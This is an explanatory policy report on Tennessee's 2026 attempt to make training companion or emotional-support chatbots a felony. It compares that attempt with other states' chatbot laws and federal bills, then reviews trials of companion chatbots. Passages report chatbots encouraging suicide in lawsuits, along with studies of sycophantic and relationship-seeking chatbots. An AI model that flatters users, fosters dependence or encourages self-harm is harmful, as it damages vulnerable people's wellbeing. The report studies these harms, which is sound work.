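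SB 1580 was the only one that put a new restriction on chatbots into law. LexBlog reported that its sponsor, Senator Page Walley, told the Senate Health and Welfare Committee he wanted to make clear that only humans can be qualified mental health professionals, though those professionals could still use AI. The bill became law around the start of April. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's weekly bulletin, *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), noted that the law lets private individuals sue. Enterprise DNA, a technology vendor, says that the civil penalty is up to $5,000 per violation and that the restriction covers both developers and deployers.

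This law overlaps with the fifth of Massey's eight prohibitions, on acting as a licensed clinician, but it concerns what a company or its product claims to be. A chatbot that explains the symptoms of depression while stating that it is software probably would not violate the law. Under the bill as filed, the explanation itself might have put the developer at risk. The law's penalty is $5,000 per violation, while the bill would have imposed at least 13.5 years in prison.

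SB 1700, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act, came from two Democrats, Senator Raumesh Akbari and Representative Harold Love Jr. It was much closer to what child safety groups were asking for elsewhere than SB 1493 was. According to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), an April list of bills, it would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Chatbots would have needed a notice that they were not human and a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Developers would have needed a parent's written consent to train a model on what a child typed.

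SB 1700 had no prison terms and regulated finished products, so most of the objections to SB 1493 did not apply to it. The full Senate still replaced the bill's whole text with a TACIR study on April 14, as the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee had proposed, nine days before doing the same to SB 1493. The legislature also told TACIR to pay for the study out of its existing budget and removed the deadline. TACIR (2026) plans to begin the study after finishing the one under Public Chapter 1066.

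### The White House and SB 2171

SB 2171 got further than any other attempt to put duties on large AI developers. Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary wrote it to cover chatbots used by minors and "catastrophic risks" from the most powerful models. Zachary called it "the AI protection bill" before the House Commerce Committee, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the hearing, *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026).

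In April, Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, told the state's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new wording reflected its comments. StateScoop could not establish which changes came from the White House, but its article *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) described a much narrower bill. The duties of "frontier developers" applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A chatbot was covered only if it earned $25 million a year and had at least a million monthly users, and bots for video games and customer service were exempt. Companies could publish summaries of their safety practices in place of fuller internal disclosures.

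Doris argued that the bill fit the administration's exceptions for state laws because it concerned child safety and transparency and did not regulate how companies build their models. SB 1493 as filed would not have fit that description, because it contained only rules for building models. Doris is a single source, and his organization works on such legislation, so it had an interest in presenting the bill as acceptable to the White House. There is no similar account of the White House commenting on SB 1493.

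The industry still opposed the bill after these changes. NetChoice's *Testimony In Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026), sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 23, called the bill's mandates vague, unworkable and in conflict with federal policy. Two weeks later, NetChoice wrote to the Commerce and Labor Committee, adding constitutional objections and arguing that startups would bear the heaviest burden. The next day, Yager presented the amendment with the million-user threshold (Citizen Portal, *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar*, 2026), which would have exempted nearly every startup.

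The House passed its version on April 16. The Senate received it on April 20 and took only the routine first step, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898*. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* lists the Senate bill as dead as of April 24, the day after the session ended.

### The suicide felony that did pass

SB 1815 came closer to the facts of the Setzer and Raine lawsuits than Massey's bill did. As filed, it created the crime of coercive suicide, a Class D felony. The crime covered anyone who intentionally encouraged a person to attempt suicide imminently, knowing that person had spoken of wanting to die. It also covered the owner of an AI system that did the same thing, if the owner "knew or reasonably should have known" that the system could do so and negligently let the victim use it.

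A prosecutor would have had to prove only that the chatbot encouraged suicide and that its owner should have foreseen this, not that anyone trained it to do so. Against a company whose safeguards had failed before, that would be much easier to prove than knowing training. This standard would also have exposed companies to prison sentences for negligence, which SB 1493 did not. Hoodline reported that legislative trackers had already flagged platform responsibility and enforcement as likely points of dispute.

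The Senate removed the AI clause on March 9, according to LegiList's *SB 1815*, but kept the crime for human offenders. The House named the bill after Grace Anne Sparks, whose mother had testified for it. It became Public Chapter 1098 and took effect on July 1, 2026, according to State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026). The law created a new felony of encouraging suicide. A person who deliberately used a chatbot to urge someone toward suicide might be guilty of it, because the filed wording covered encouragement "in any manner", but the legislature removed the part that would have made a company responsible for what its chatbot said on its own.

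### Possible reasons for dropping the felony

Massey and Littleton do not appear to have explained the change publicly, and TACIR's account of the bill gives no reason for it. Possible explanations follow, with the evidence for each.

Legislators may have thought that the felony would not survive in court. The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, a week after the Senate committee's vote and two weeks before the House committee's, and the ruling made several of the eight prohibitions harder to defend. According to BillTrack50's summary, TACIR must examine constitutional concerns, among other subjects, in its SB 1700 study. Someone in the legislature was evidently thinking about those concerns, though SB 1700 is a different bill.

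Federal pressure is also a plausible reason for the change. Trump's executive order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, and the sponsors of SB 2171 adjusted their bill, apparently to suit the White House. A felony for training models was far more exposed to a federal challenge than a duty to publish safety plans. But the adjusted bill failed too, so the administration's approval was not enough to get a bill through the Senate.

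Cost is a weaker explanation. A new Class A felony can mean decades of prison spending, and Baker Donelson described the state's revenue growth that year as tepid. But few people would have been convicted of training a chatbot, and the legislature still passed SB 1815 after holding it "behind the budget" for part of the spring. The state uses that term for bills that must wait until members know how much money is left.

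The timing may have been one reason the legislature chose a study. The 114th General Assembly ended on April 23, so any bill that failed that day would have had to start again in 2027, and Littleton was retiring. A study gave her and Massey a law on the subject without requiring their colleagues to agree on what a chatbot may say. Many members may also have wanted to know more.

The fate of the other bills suggests that legislators objected to more than the 15-year sentences. They could have substituted a fine or kept the civil suit. They could also have passed SB 1700, which had no felony, or the narrowed SB 2171. Instead they restricted claims that an AI is a therapist, penalized encouraging suicide, and left every proposal to hold developers responsible for a chatbot's conversation unpassed or under study. That pattern fits several of the explanations above, including industry opposition,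 but does not prove any of them.

### Why so many pages still describe a felony

Some reports wrongly described the felony as law. AI Productivity's *Tennessee Makes AI Companion Training a Felony Under Two New Bills* said the state had "just passed" both SB 1580 and SB 1493. Only SB 1580 passed with its restriction intact. AI Newspaper Today's *Tennessee Bans AI Therapy Bots, Criminalizes Training Models That Encourage Suicide* made the same mistake in its headline, although the article itself described the felony as a separate bill that was still pending.

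Others misread the bill's progress. The Slashdot post by schwit1 combined the text as filed with the news that the Senate Judiciary Committee had "already approved it 7-0", but left out the committee's recommended amendment. Bill Sponsor's *Tennessee Senate Bill 1493* (2026) lists the bill as passing the House on January 14, when it had only cleared its second consideration in the Senate. The House did not vote on it for another three months.

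The most persistent errors come from the trackers' summaries. When a member files a bill, the legislature publishes a short description that begins "As introduced", and tracking sites copy it. The description is accurate for the filed text, but if a site later updates the bill's status and not its description, the original version appears to have passed. BillTrack50's page for SB 1493 did this in May. It recorded that both chambers had approved the bill and sent it to the governor, above an automatically generated summary stating that the "law is set to take effect on July 1, 2026".

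LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB1493* makes the same mistake more confusingly. It gives May 22 as the date of passage, then warns that the bill could deter developers "if enacted" and describes violations as Class A felonies. Ungovr, a catalog of AI laws, still listed SB 1493 under proposed legislation as a "Criminal Training Bill", even though its entry noted that the bill, which by then contained only the study, had gone to the governor.

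The House bill's number can also mislead readers. HB 1455 stopped moving once the House substituted the Senate bill on April 23, so no later action would prompt a site to update its page. PRIA still labels it "In Committee". FastDemocracy's page for HB 1455 showed nothing after the December filing, though its page for SB 1493 correctly described the TACIR study. A reader who searched only for HB 1455 would have found a pending felony bill, even though the Senate bill had become a law requiring a study instead.

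Some coverage of SB 1700 was similarly misleading. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee SB 1700 CHAT Act 2026* (2026) announced that the House had unanimously approved comprehensive safety and privacy requirements for chatbots, a week after the Senate had deleted all of them. Even a specialist source, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) of April 20, could leave a false impression, because it listed SB 1700 among chatbot bills that had advanced without mentioning that the bill now only ordered a study.

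A reader can avoid these mistakes by looking for a description that begins "As enacted", or for the public chapter number, which the state assigns only to the final text. The correct description of SB 1493 is a single sentence about TACIR that does not contain the words "Class A felony".

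## What other states and Congress did about the same conduct

New York and California already had laws on companion chatbots when Massey filed SB 1493, and Washington, Oregon and Colorado passed their own in 2026. All five put duties on companies that offer chatbots to the public, and none makes it a crime to train a model. They leave adults free to use a chatbot for companionship or comfort.

| Law | What it regulates | Whom it protects | Main requirements | Who enforces it |
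|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1493 as filed (never law) | Training | Everyone | No training for any of the eight acts | Prosecutors and injured people |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 5, 2025) | Deployment | All users | Notice that the chatbot is not human, procedure for suicidal users | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 (in force since January 1, 2026) | Deployment | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Notice if users could be misled, suicide procedure, break reminders for minors | Injured people |
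| Washington HB 2225 (from January 1, 2027) | Deployment and design | All users, with extra rules for minors | Regular notices, suicide procedure, no manipulation of minors | Attorney general and injured people, under consumer protection law |
| Oregon SB 1546 (from January 1, 2027) | Deployment and design | All users, with extra rules for likely minors | Suicide procedure with follow-up, no simulated romance or dependence with minors | Injured people |
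| Colorado HB26-1263 (duties from January 1, 2027) | Deployment, design and advertising | All users, with extra rules for minors | Age estimates, suicide procedure, no claims to equal a professional | Attorney general, in an earlier version of the bill |

### The California and New York laws

California's governor signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, two months before Massey filed her bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot in almost the same words that SB 1493 used for an "artificial intelligence chatbot", including "adaptive, human-like responses" and the user's "social needs", and it has the same three exceptions. Tennessee's drafters very probably copied the definition and exceptions, either directly or from another bill. Their general definition of artificial intelligence closely matches the one in New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General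 Business Law Section 1700*, whose wording is common in American AI laws.

Tennessee's borrowing from California may explain why the exemptions in SB 1493 were so doubtful. California's exemptions work because every duty in its law concerns companion chatbots, and an exempt product does not count as one. Tennessee's bill kept California's exceptions in its definition of a chatbot but used a broader term to define the offense.

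California regulates the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, and the operator must publish its details on its website. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made, without identifying anyone.

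An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to keep the chatbot from directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that these rules depend on actual knowledge of the user's age. A company that never asks users their age may therefore owe a 13-year-old no more than it owes an adult, apart from a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

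Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If an operator ignored a user's suicidal messages on five occasions and a court counted each as a violation, a user with an injury but little measurable loss could recover $5,000, compared with the fixed $150,000 in Tennessee's bill as filed.

California's SB 243 requires the suicide protocols Megan Garcia had asked for. It does little about the rest of her complaint, because a chatbot may still tell a 14-year-old that it loves him if it stays within the limits on sexual content.

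New York's legislature passed a shorter law as part of a budget bill, according to *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* bars anyone from providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a service such as the 988 hotline. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Unlike California, New York requires the notice even if nobody could be misled.

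The New York law has no separate rules for minors. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It does not give a user's family a new right to sue, so the two states impose similar duties but enforce them in nearly opposite ways.

### The laws of 2026

Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) opens with a finding that companion chatbots may offer benefits "such as accessible emotional support", alongside significant risks for minors. Washington's legislature finished work on the bill a week before Tennessee's Senate Judiciary Committee voted to recommend SB 1493, whose official text still made it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support.

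Washington requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. Operators must also try to keep a chatbot from claiming to be human when a user asks. With minors, they must take reasonable measures against eight kinds of "manipulative engagement techniques". These include imitating a romantic partner, acting lonely when the minor wants to leave, encouraging secrets from parents, and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going.

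One of the eight items on Washington's list forbids outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. This is close to Massey's clause on isolation, but the word "exclusive" narrows the rule on emotional support. A chatbot can comfort a teenager and suggest talking to an aunt without breaking Washington's rule, while training it to give the same reply would have violated the emotional support clause in Tennessee's bill. Washington's list also has vague phrases, such as "excessive praise", but a company that misjudges one risks a consumer protection suit rather than a prison term.

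On March 31, Oregon enacted *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026). The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so a general assistant that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings unprompted would seem to fall outside the law. Unlike Tennessee's bill, Oregon's law exempts software that operates solely to support patient care in a facility.

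When an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18, Oregon's act requires it to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence, or using guilt to keep the user from leaving. Gluck warns that such rules may raise First Amendment concerns. Unlike California's and Washington's acts, Oregon's has no clause preserving the rest of the act if a court strikes down part of it. According to *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a guide by the law firm Miller Nash, the act gives the attorney general no power to enforce it, so enforcement depends on private suits.

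Colorado's HB26-1263, which became law on May 29, applies to more products. It covers any publicly available AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), whether or not the system acts as a companion. That wording should cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine reportedly began using for homework. Operators must estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, so they have less room than under California's law to avoid learning that a user is a minor. They may not offer minors points or rewards for longer use, and must take technically feasible measures to prevent chatbots from making statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence.

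The Colorado act also forbids operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. The final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), lists health care, law, mental health and dietetics. The ban resembles the therapist law that Tennessee passed in 2026, and a chatbot can still explain a diagnosis if the explanation isn't presented as equivalent to a professional's services. An earlier version of the bill from the Colorado General Assembly made a violation a deceptive trade practice with a civil penalty of $1,000. Murray reported in The Denver Post article *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final bill was too weak.

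New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing S 9051, which still needed the governor's signature. The New York State Senate's text describes the bill as prohibiting AI companions from using features "considered unsafe for minors", so a companion without those features might remain legal. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported fines of up to $25,000 per violation, but its headline was premature, and its description of the bill as a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18 may have been too broad.

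### A 15-year-old who tells a companion app about suicidal thoughts

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to act as a devoted friend, finishes the work in autumn 2026 and offers it as an app. One night in January 2027, a 15-year-old who has mentioned being in tenth grade writes that he does not want to be alive. The chatbot gives him a hotline number, but an hour later he writes the same thing.

If Tennessee's bill had become law as filed, the company would already have committed a felony by training the model to act as a companion, provided it did the training in Tennessee. But the bill gave the company no duty toward the boy once he wrote, so it would not have had to detect his message, refer him to anyone, check his age or tell him that he was talking to a machine. Training the model to console someone in his position would have been a further violation. If the chatbot had encouraged him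 to kill himself because its safeguards failed, the company would not have violated the suicide clause unless it had knowingly trained the model to do so. His parents could have sued over the companionship training for $150,000 or their actual damages.

Under California's SB 243, the company's legal position depends on what the app does that night. The company must have a procedure to prevent suicide or self-harm content, and the app must refer the boy to a crisis service after his first message, whatever his age. Giving him the hotline number satisfies the referral requirement, but the law is less clear about what the app should do when he repeats himself. Whether he gets break reminders depends on whether the company knows he is 15, and a passing remark about tenth grade may not prove that it does. The company may train its chatbot to be kind to him, and it does not have to alert his parents.

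Oregon's law applies if the app remembers him, raises emotional topics unprompted and discusses his personal life, as a devoted friend presumably would. After the first message, the app must give him contact information and a link for the 988 lifeline, or for a youth peer-support line if the company has identified him as under 25. After the second, its procedure must provide for "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices. The law does not define this, and Gluck notes that it is unclear how active a role companies must take. It might mean asking him more directly about his safety or handing him over to a trained person. His mention of tenth grade probably gives the company reason to believe he is a minor, so it must also try to prevent the chatbot from answering as a lonely girlfriend who needs him.

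California and Oregon both regulate whoever offers the chatbot to users in the state, so a company cannot avoid either law by renting a model or training one elsewhere. The developer of a rented model has no duties to the app's users under either law unless it also operates or controls the app. Under SB 1493, the developer would have been a more likely defendant than the app's operator.

If the boy dies and the company never had a suicide procedure, his family has to show under either law that its absence caused them an injury, but not what the company knew when it trained the model. That claim is much more practical, since the family can check whether the company published a procedure and read the chatbot's answers.

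### Criminal penalties and fines in other proposals

The *GUARD Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, is the closest federal counterpart to the Tennessee felony. As introduced, the bill would make it an offense to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexually explicit conduct, with a fine of up to $100,000. A companion provision covers self-harm and violence.

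The Senate Judiciary Committee considered an amended text of the GUARD Act that dropped "design, develop" and punished only making a chatbot publicly available. The amended text based the sexual-content offense on what the chatbot actually does, such as engaging minors in sexually explicit conduct or showing them such material, rather than on the risk of solicitation. It also raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offense. The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, a week after Tennessee dropped its felony, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The vote sent the bill to the full Senate.

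The offense differs from SB 1493's "knowingly train" offense in almost every element. A company would commit it by releasing a chatbot, so the location of the computers would not matter. Recklessness would be enough, which would make it easier to prosecute a company that knew its safeguards were failing and kept the product available. The harm has to involve minors, so a company could train a chatbot to console adults without risking prosecution for this offense. The penalties are fines, not 15 years in prison.

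The bill also bans AI companions for minors and requires age checks, and most of the criticism concerns those parts. The EFF, a digital rights group, called it "an age-gating mandate" that could apply to nearly every public chatbot. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots* reported critics' worries that minors could lose homework help and that large fines would push companies to block minors from basic tools. Adults would also have to prove their age, which SB 1493 did not require of anyone.

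Ohio's HB 524 covers conduct similar to the first of Massey's eight acts but has no criminal penalty. According to NBC 4's *Lawmakers seek to create penalties for AI models that encourage suicide* (2026), the bill would let the state attorney general fine a company up to $50,000 if its model suggested or encouraged self-harm, suicidal thoughts or public violence. The money would go to the 988 lifeline. Representative Ty Mathews, a sponsor, compared the bill to traffic law, saying that nothing stops his car from going 175 miles an hour but there is a penalty if it does. Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, was skeptical of AI regulation but said that any rule should address actual harms rather than the technology itself. HB 524 fits that standard much better than a ban on training does.

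Missouri's *HB 1742* was closer to Massey's clauses on companionship and simulated humans. It would have banned minors from using companion chatbots for recreation or company, and required systems that detect and prevent emotional dependence in any user. It would also have prohibited "a human-like avatar, or other representations of humans", even for adults. The bill's summary describes rules for websites and apps, but no felony for training.

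### Parental control in the CHATBOT Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced a bill in April 2026 that would leave most decisions about children's chatbot use to parents. The *CHATBOT Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would allow a child under 13 to use a chatbot only through a family account, and would require a company to get a parent's verified consent before a teenager could open an account. Parents with family accounts could limit time, turn off rewards and notifications, and block purchases. If a parent consented but did not set up a family account, the company would have to lock the teenager's account to the default settings, which Cruz described as the most protective.

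According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026), the amended bill would require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts in minors, refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parents.

Garcia said she learned of her son's conversations only after his death, so a notice to parents addresses part of what happened to her family. Consent alone is weaker protection, because a parent who approves a homework tool cannot foresee that it will become a confidant. The notice depends on a family account, which is optional for teenagers. Some teenagers, including those whose trouble is at home, may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to tell their parents. SB 1493 gave parents no say beforehand, since a developer could not lawfully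 train a companion even if every user's parents approved. But it also covered adults like Paul Hebert, whom the CHATBOT Act would not protect.

The Senate committee approved the amended CHATBOT Act by voice vote on August 5, 2026, along with a bill to ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit what chatbots retain about them. The House had already passed its own online safety package on June 29, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash between the chambers because several senators had called the House package "toothless".

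### Lawsuits under existing law

Meanwhile, families were suing under older laws. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits, including Garcia's, by families who blamed chatbots for harming their children, according to Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service. The families reached these agreements without a chatbot statute and without having to prove that anyone had knowingly trained a model to do harm. But a settlement does not establish fault or set a precedent.

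One of the better arguments for criminal penalties is that lawsuits for money have limits. An insolvent company may pay injured families only a fraction of what it owes them, and its managers usually aren't personally liable for the rest, but a criminal sentence stays with the person convicted. This argument supports holding individuals responsible for serious misconduct, but it is weaker support for the felony in SB 1493, which would have applied to an engineer who trained a chatbot to be consoling even if no user ever came to harm.

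Suits like these also come too late for the person harmed, as when the Raines sued OpenAI after their son's death. Existing law did not clearly require companies to have a suicide-prevention procedure before anyone was hurt. The laws in California and New York do, without making violations a felony. It is harder to judge whether the threat of prison would make companies more careful, because none of the five states with chatbot laws has tried it.

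## The commission's study and the evidence before it, June to December 2026

The legislature created TACIR, the commission that inherited the bill, in 1978 to study how federal, state and local governments work together. TACIR does not specialize in technology, and the agenda for its June 2026 meeting included ambulance services, speech therapy and the licensing of barbers. By TACIR's count, 11 of its 25 members represent the legislature, 10 come from local government, two come from the executive branch and two are private citizens.

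Senator Ken Yager chairs the commission, according to its agenda (TACIR, 2026). He cosponsored SB 1493 and wrote SB 2171, the bill on safety plans that died in the Senate, so he has a known view on whether large AI companies need new duties. However, the staff write the report and the whole commission votes on it.

### The research plan

The staff finished their plan for the study on June 1, 2026. In it, TACIR defines the problem as chatbots that sometimes give inaccurate or dangerous information, make mental illness or delusions worse, encourage emotional dependency, and encourage people to harm themselves or others. Unlike Massey's list, this definition includes delusions, which Paul Hebert had complained of and the bill as filed left out. It also differs in naming dependency as the harm, whereas the bill would have banned emotional support and companionship whether or not anyone became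 dependent.

The staff intend to interview the sponsors, AI researchers, chatbot companies, clinicians, school counselors, child safety advocates and officials from states with similar laws. They also list the attorney general's office and the District Attorneys General Conference, which could tell them whether a crime like the one in the bill could be prosecuted. The list is open-ended but does not include adults who use companion chatbots, who would have lost the most under the felony.

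The plan could mislead the commission by describing President Trump's executive order as making an exception for child safety protections. That exception does not extend to lawsuits or broadband money, so a Tennessee law limited to minors would be less safe from federal action than the plan implies.

Under the plan, the staff had until July to gather evidence and until the end of August to draw up options. They were to choose draft recommendations in September and write the report in October and November. The plan also called for a panel discussion at the commission's summer meeting, a draft for comment at its fall meeting, and a vote on the final report in January 2027.

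As of December 5, 2026, no draft, recommendation or record of the panel was public. TACIR's *Commission Meetings* page has listed December 17 as the next meeting since mid-August, so the full commission does not seem to have met in between. The panel may have been postponed to December, or the staff may have dropped it. The draft could still reach members on December 17 and technically arrive in fall, as scheduled, but the commission would then have 45 days to comment on, revise and approve the report before the January 31 deadline.

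Massey does not appear to have said publicly whether she will file another chatbot bill in 2027. Littleton has retired, so any new version will need a different House sponsor.

The same staff will then start the study that replaced SB 1700, under Public Chapter 1082. It covers economic and fiscal effects and the legal and constitutional limits on regulating AI. TACIR plans to collect evidence from January to July 2027 and approve a final report in January 2028. This order is awkward because the commission will recommend ways to reduce the risks a year before it finishes examining which of those measures the Constitution allows. However, the staff plan to consult legal experts for the first study, which may catch the worst problems.

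### Trials of chatbots that offer support or friendship

The bill as filed was based on the assumption that emotional support and companionship from a chatbot are bad for people. The best way to test that is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to different chatbots, or to none. The groups are then alike at the start, so any later difference probably comes from the chatbot.

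*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports a three-week trial of chatbot flattery with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day, and a fourth used no chatbot. The first group's chatbot agreed with whatever the user thought, the second's stayed impartial and the third's argued back. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone.

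Participants with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those with the impartial one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, since a random person from the agreeable group would be less satisfied than a random person from the impartial group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but they compared people with the chatbot differently. Participants with the agreeable version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

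These results are evidence against constant agreement. They do not show that confiding in a chatbot does harm, because participants with the impartial version confided in theirs too. The trial may understate the effect of a real companion, since its chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one.

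*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to what the bill would have banned. The researchers found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and they could strengthen or weaken it. They randomly assigned people to one of five strengths of that pattern, to emotional conversations or debates about British politics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. In one of the two studies, people talked to the chatbot every day for four weeks.

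Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible improvement in participants' psychological or social health. That is disappointing for companies that sell companionship as a remedy for loneliness, but it is also weak support for a felony, because a product that doesn't help people doesn't necessarily harm them. The researchers changed the model's manner without retraining it, so the bill as filed might not have covered a companion built the same way.

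OpenAI and MIT ran the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The voices at first seemed better than text on both loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

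News coverage focused on another result, that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more, so this result, like a survey's, cannot show that heavier use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall.

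The clearest benefits come from chatbots built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team had trained on therapist-patient dialogues written for the purpose. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half of them access for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

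People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make the treatment being tested look more effective. Staff also watched Therabot's conversations for signs of danger, and few commercial products have that supervision. The benefits may not last, either. Virginia's technology commission, whose review of the research appears below, cites a study of treatment chatbots in which symptoms improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three. Still, Therabot's developers deliberately trained it to provide emotional support, and a Tennessee university that did the same would have committed a Class A felony under the bill as filed.

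The results for ordinary AI companions are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The longest of these experiments lasted a week. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given the humans an advantage. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to a companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on their social lives.

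The main trials recruited adults, and none lasted as long as the relationships that Megan Garcia and the Raines described. They also report averages, which would look fine even if a companion mildly cheered up 99 people and drove one into a crisis. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, treats dependence and loss of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population.

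### Why surveys cannot settle the question

Surveys include the young people whom trials leave out, but they can only show correlations. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that associate using AI companions with greater loneliness and less offline social contact, and others that suggest companions can relieve loneliness.

Where users of companion chatbots are lonelier, there are at least three possible explanations. A teenager may see less of her friends because she spends her evenings with a chatbot. She may have turned to the chatbot because she had nobody to see. Or her family may have moved to a new town, which took her away from her friends and left her with empty evenings to fill with a chatbot. All three would produce the same answers in a survey, but a ban on companions would help only in the first case. In the second, it would take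 away something she uses to cope.

Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, the service Sewell Setzer had used, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

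The connection was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in intensive use, roughly the gap between an average user and one in the top sixth, was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people. One standard deviation more time with people was associated with about 0.14 of a standard deviation more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 of a standard deviation, too small to notice in one person's life. Involvement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

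The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which had changed first. Almost two thirds of the original group had dropped out by then. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of time with others, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots replace human company, at least over three weeks.

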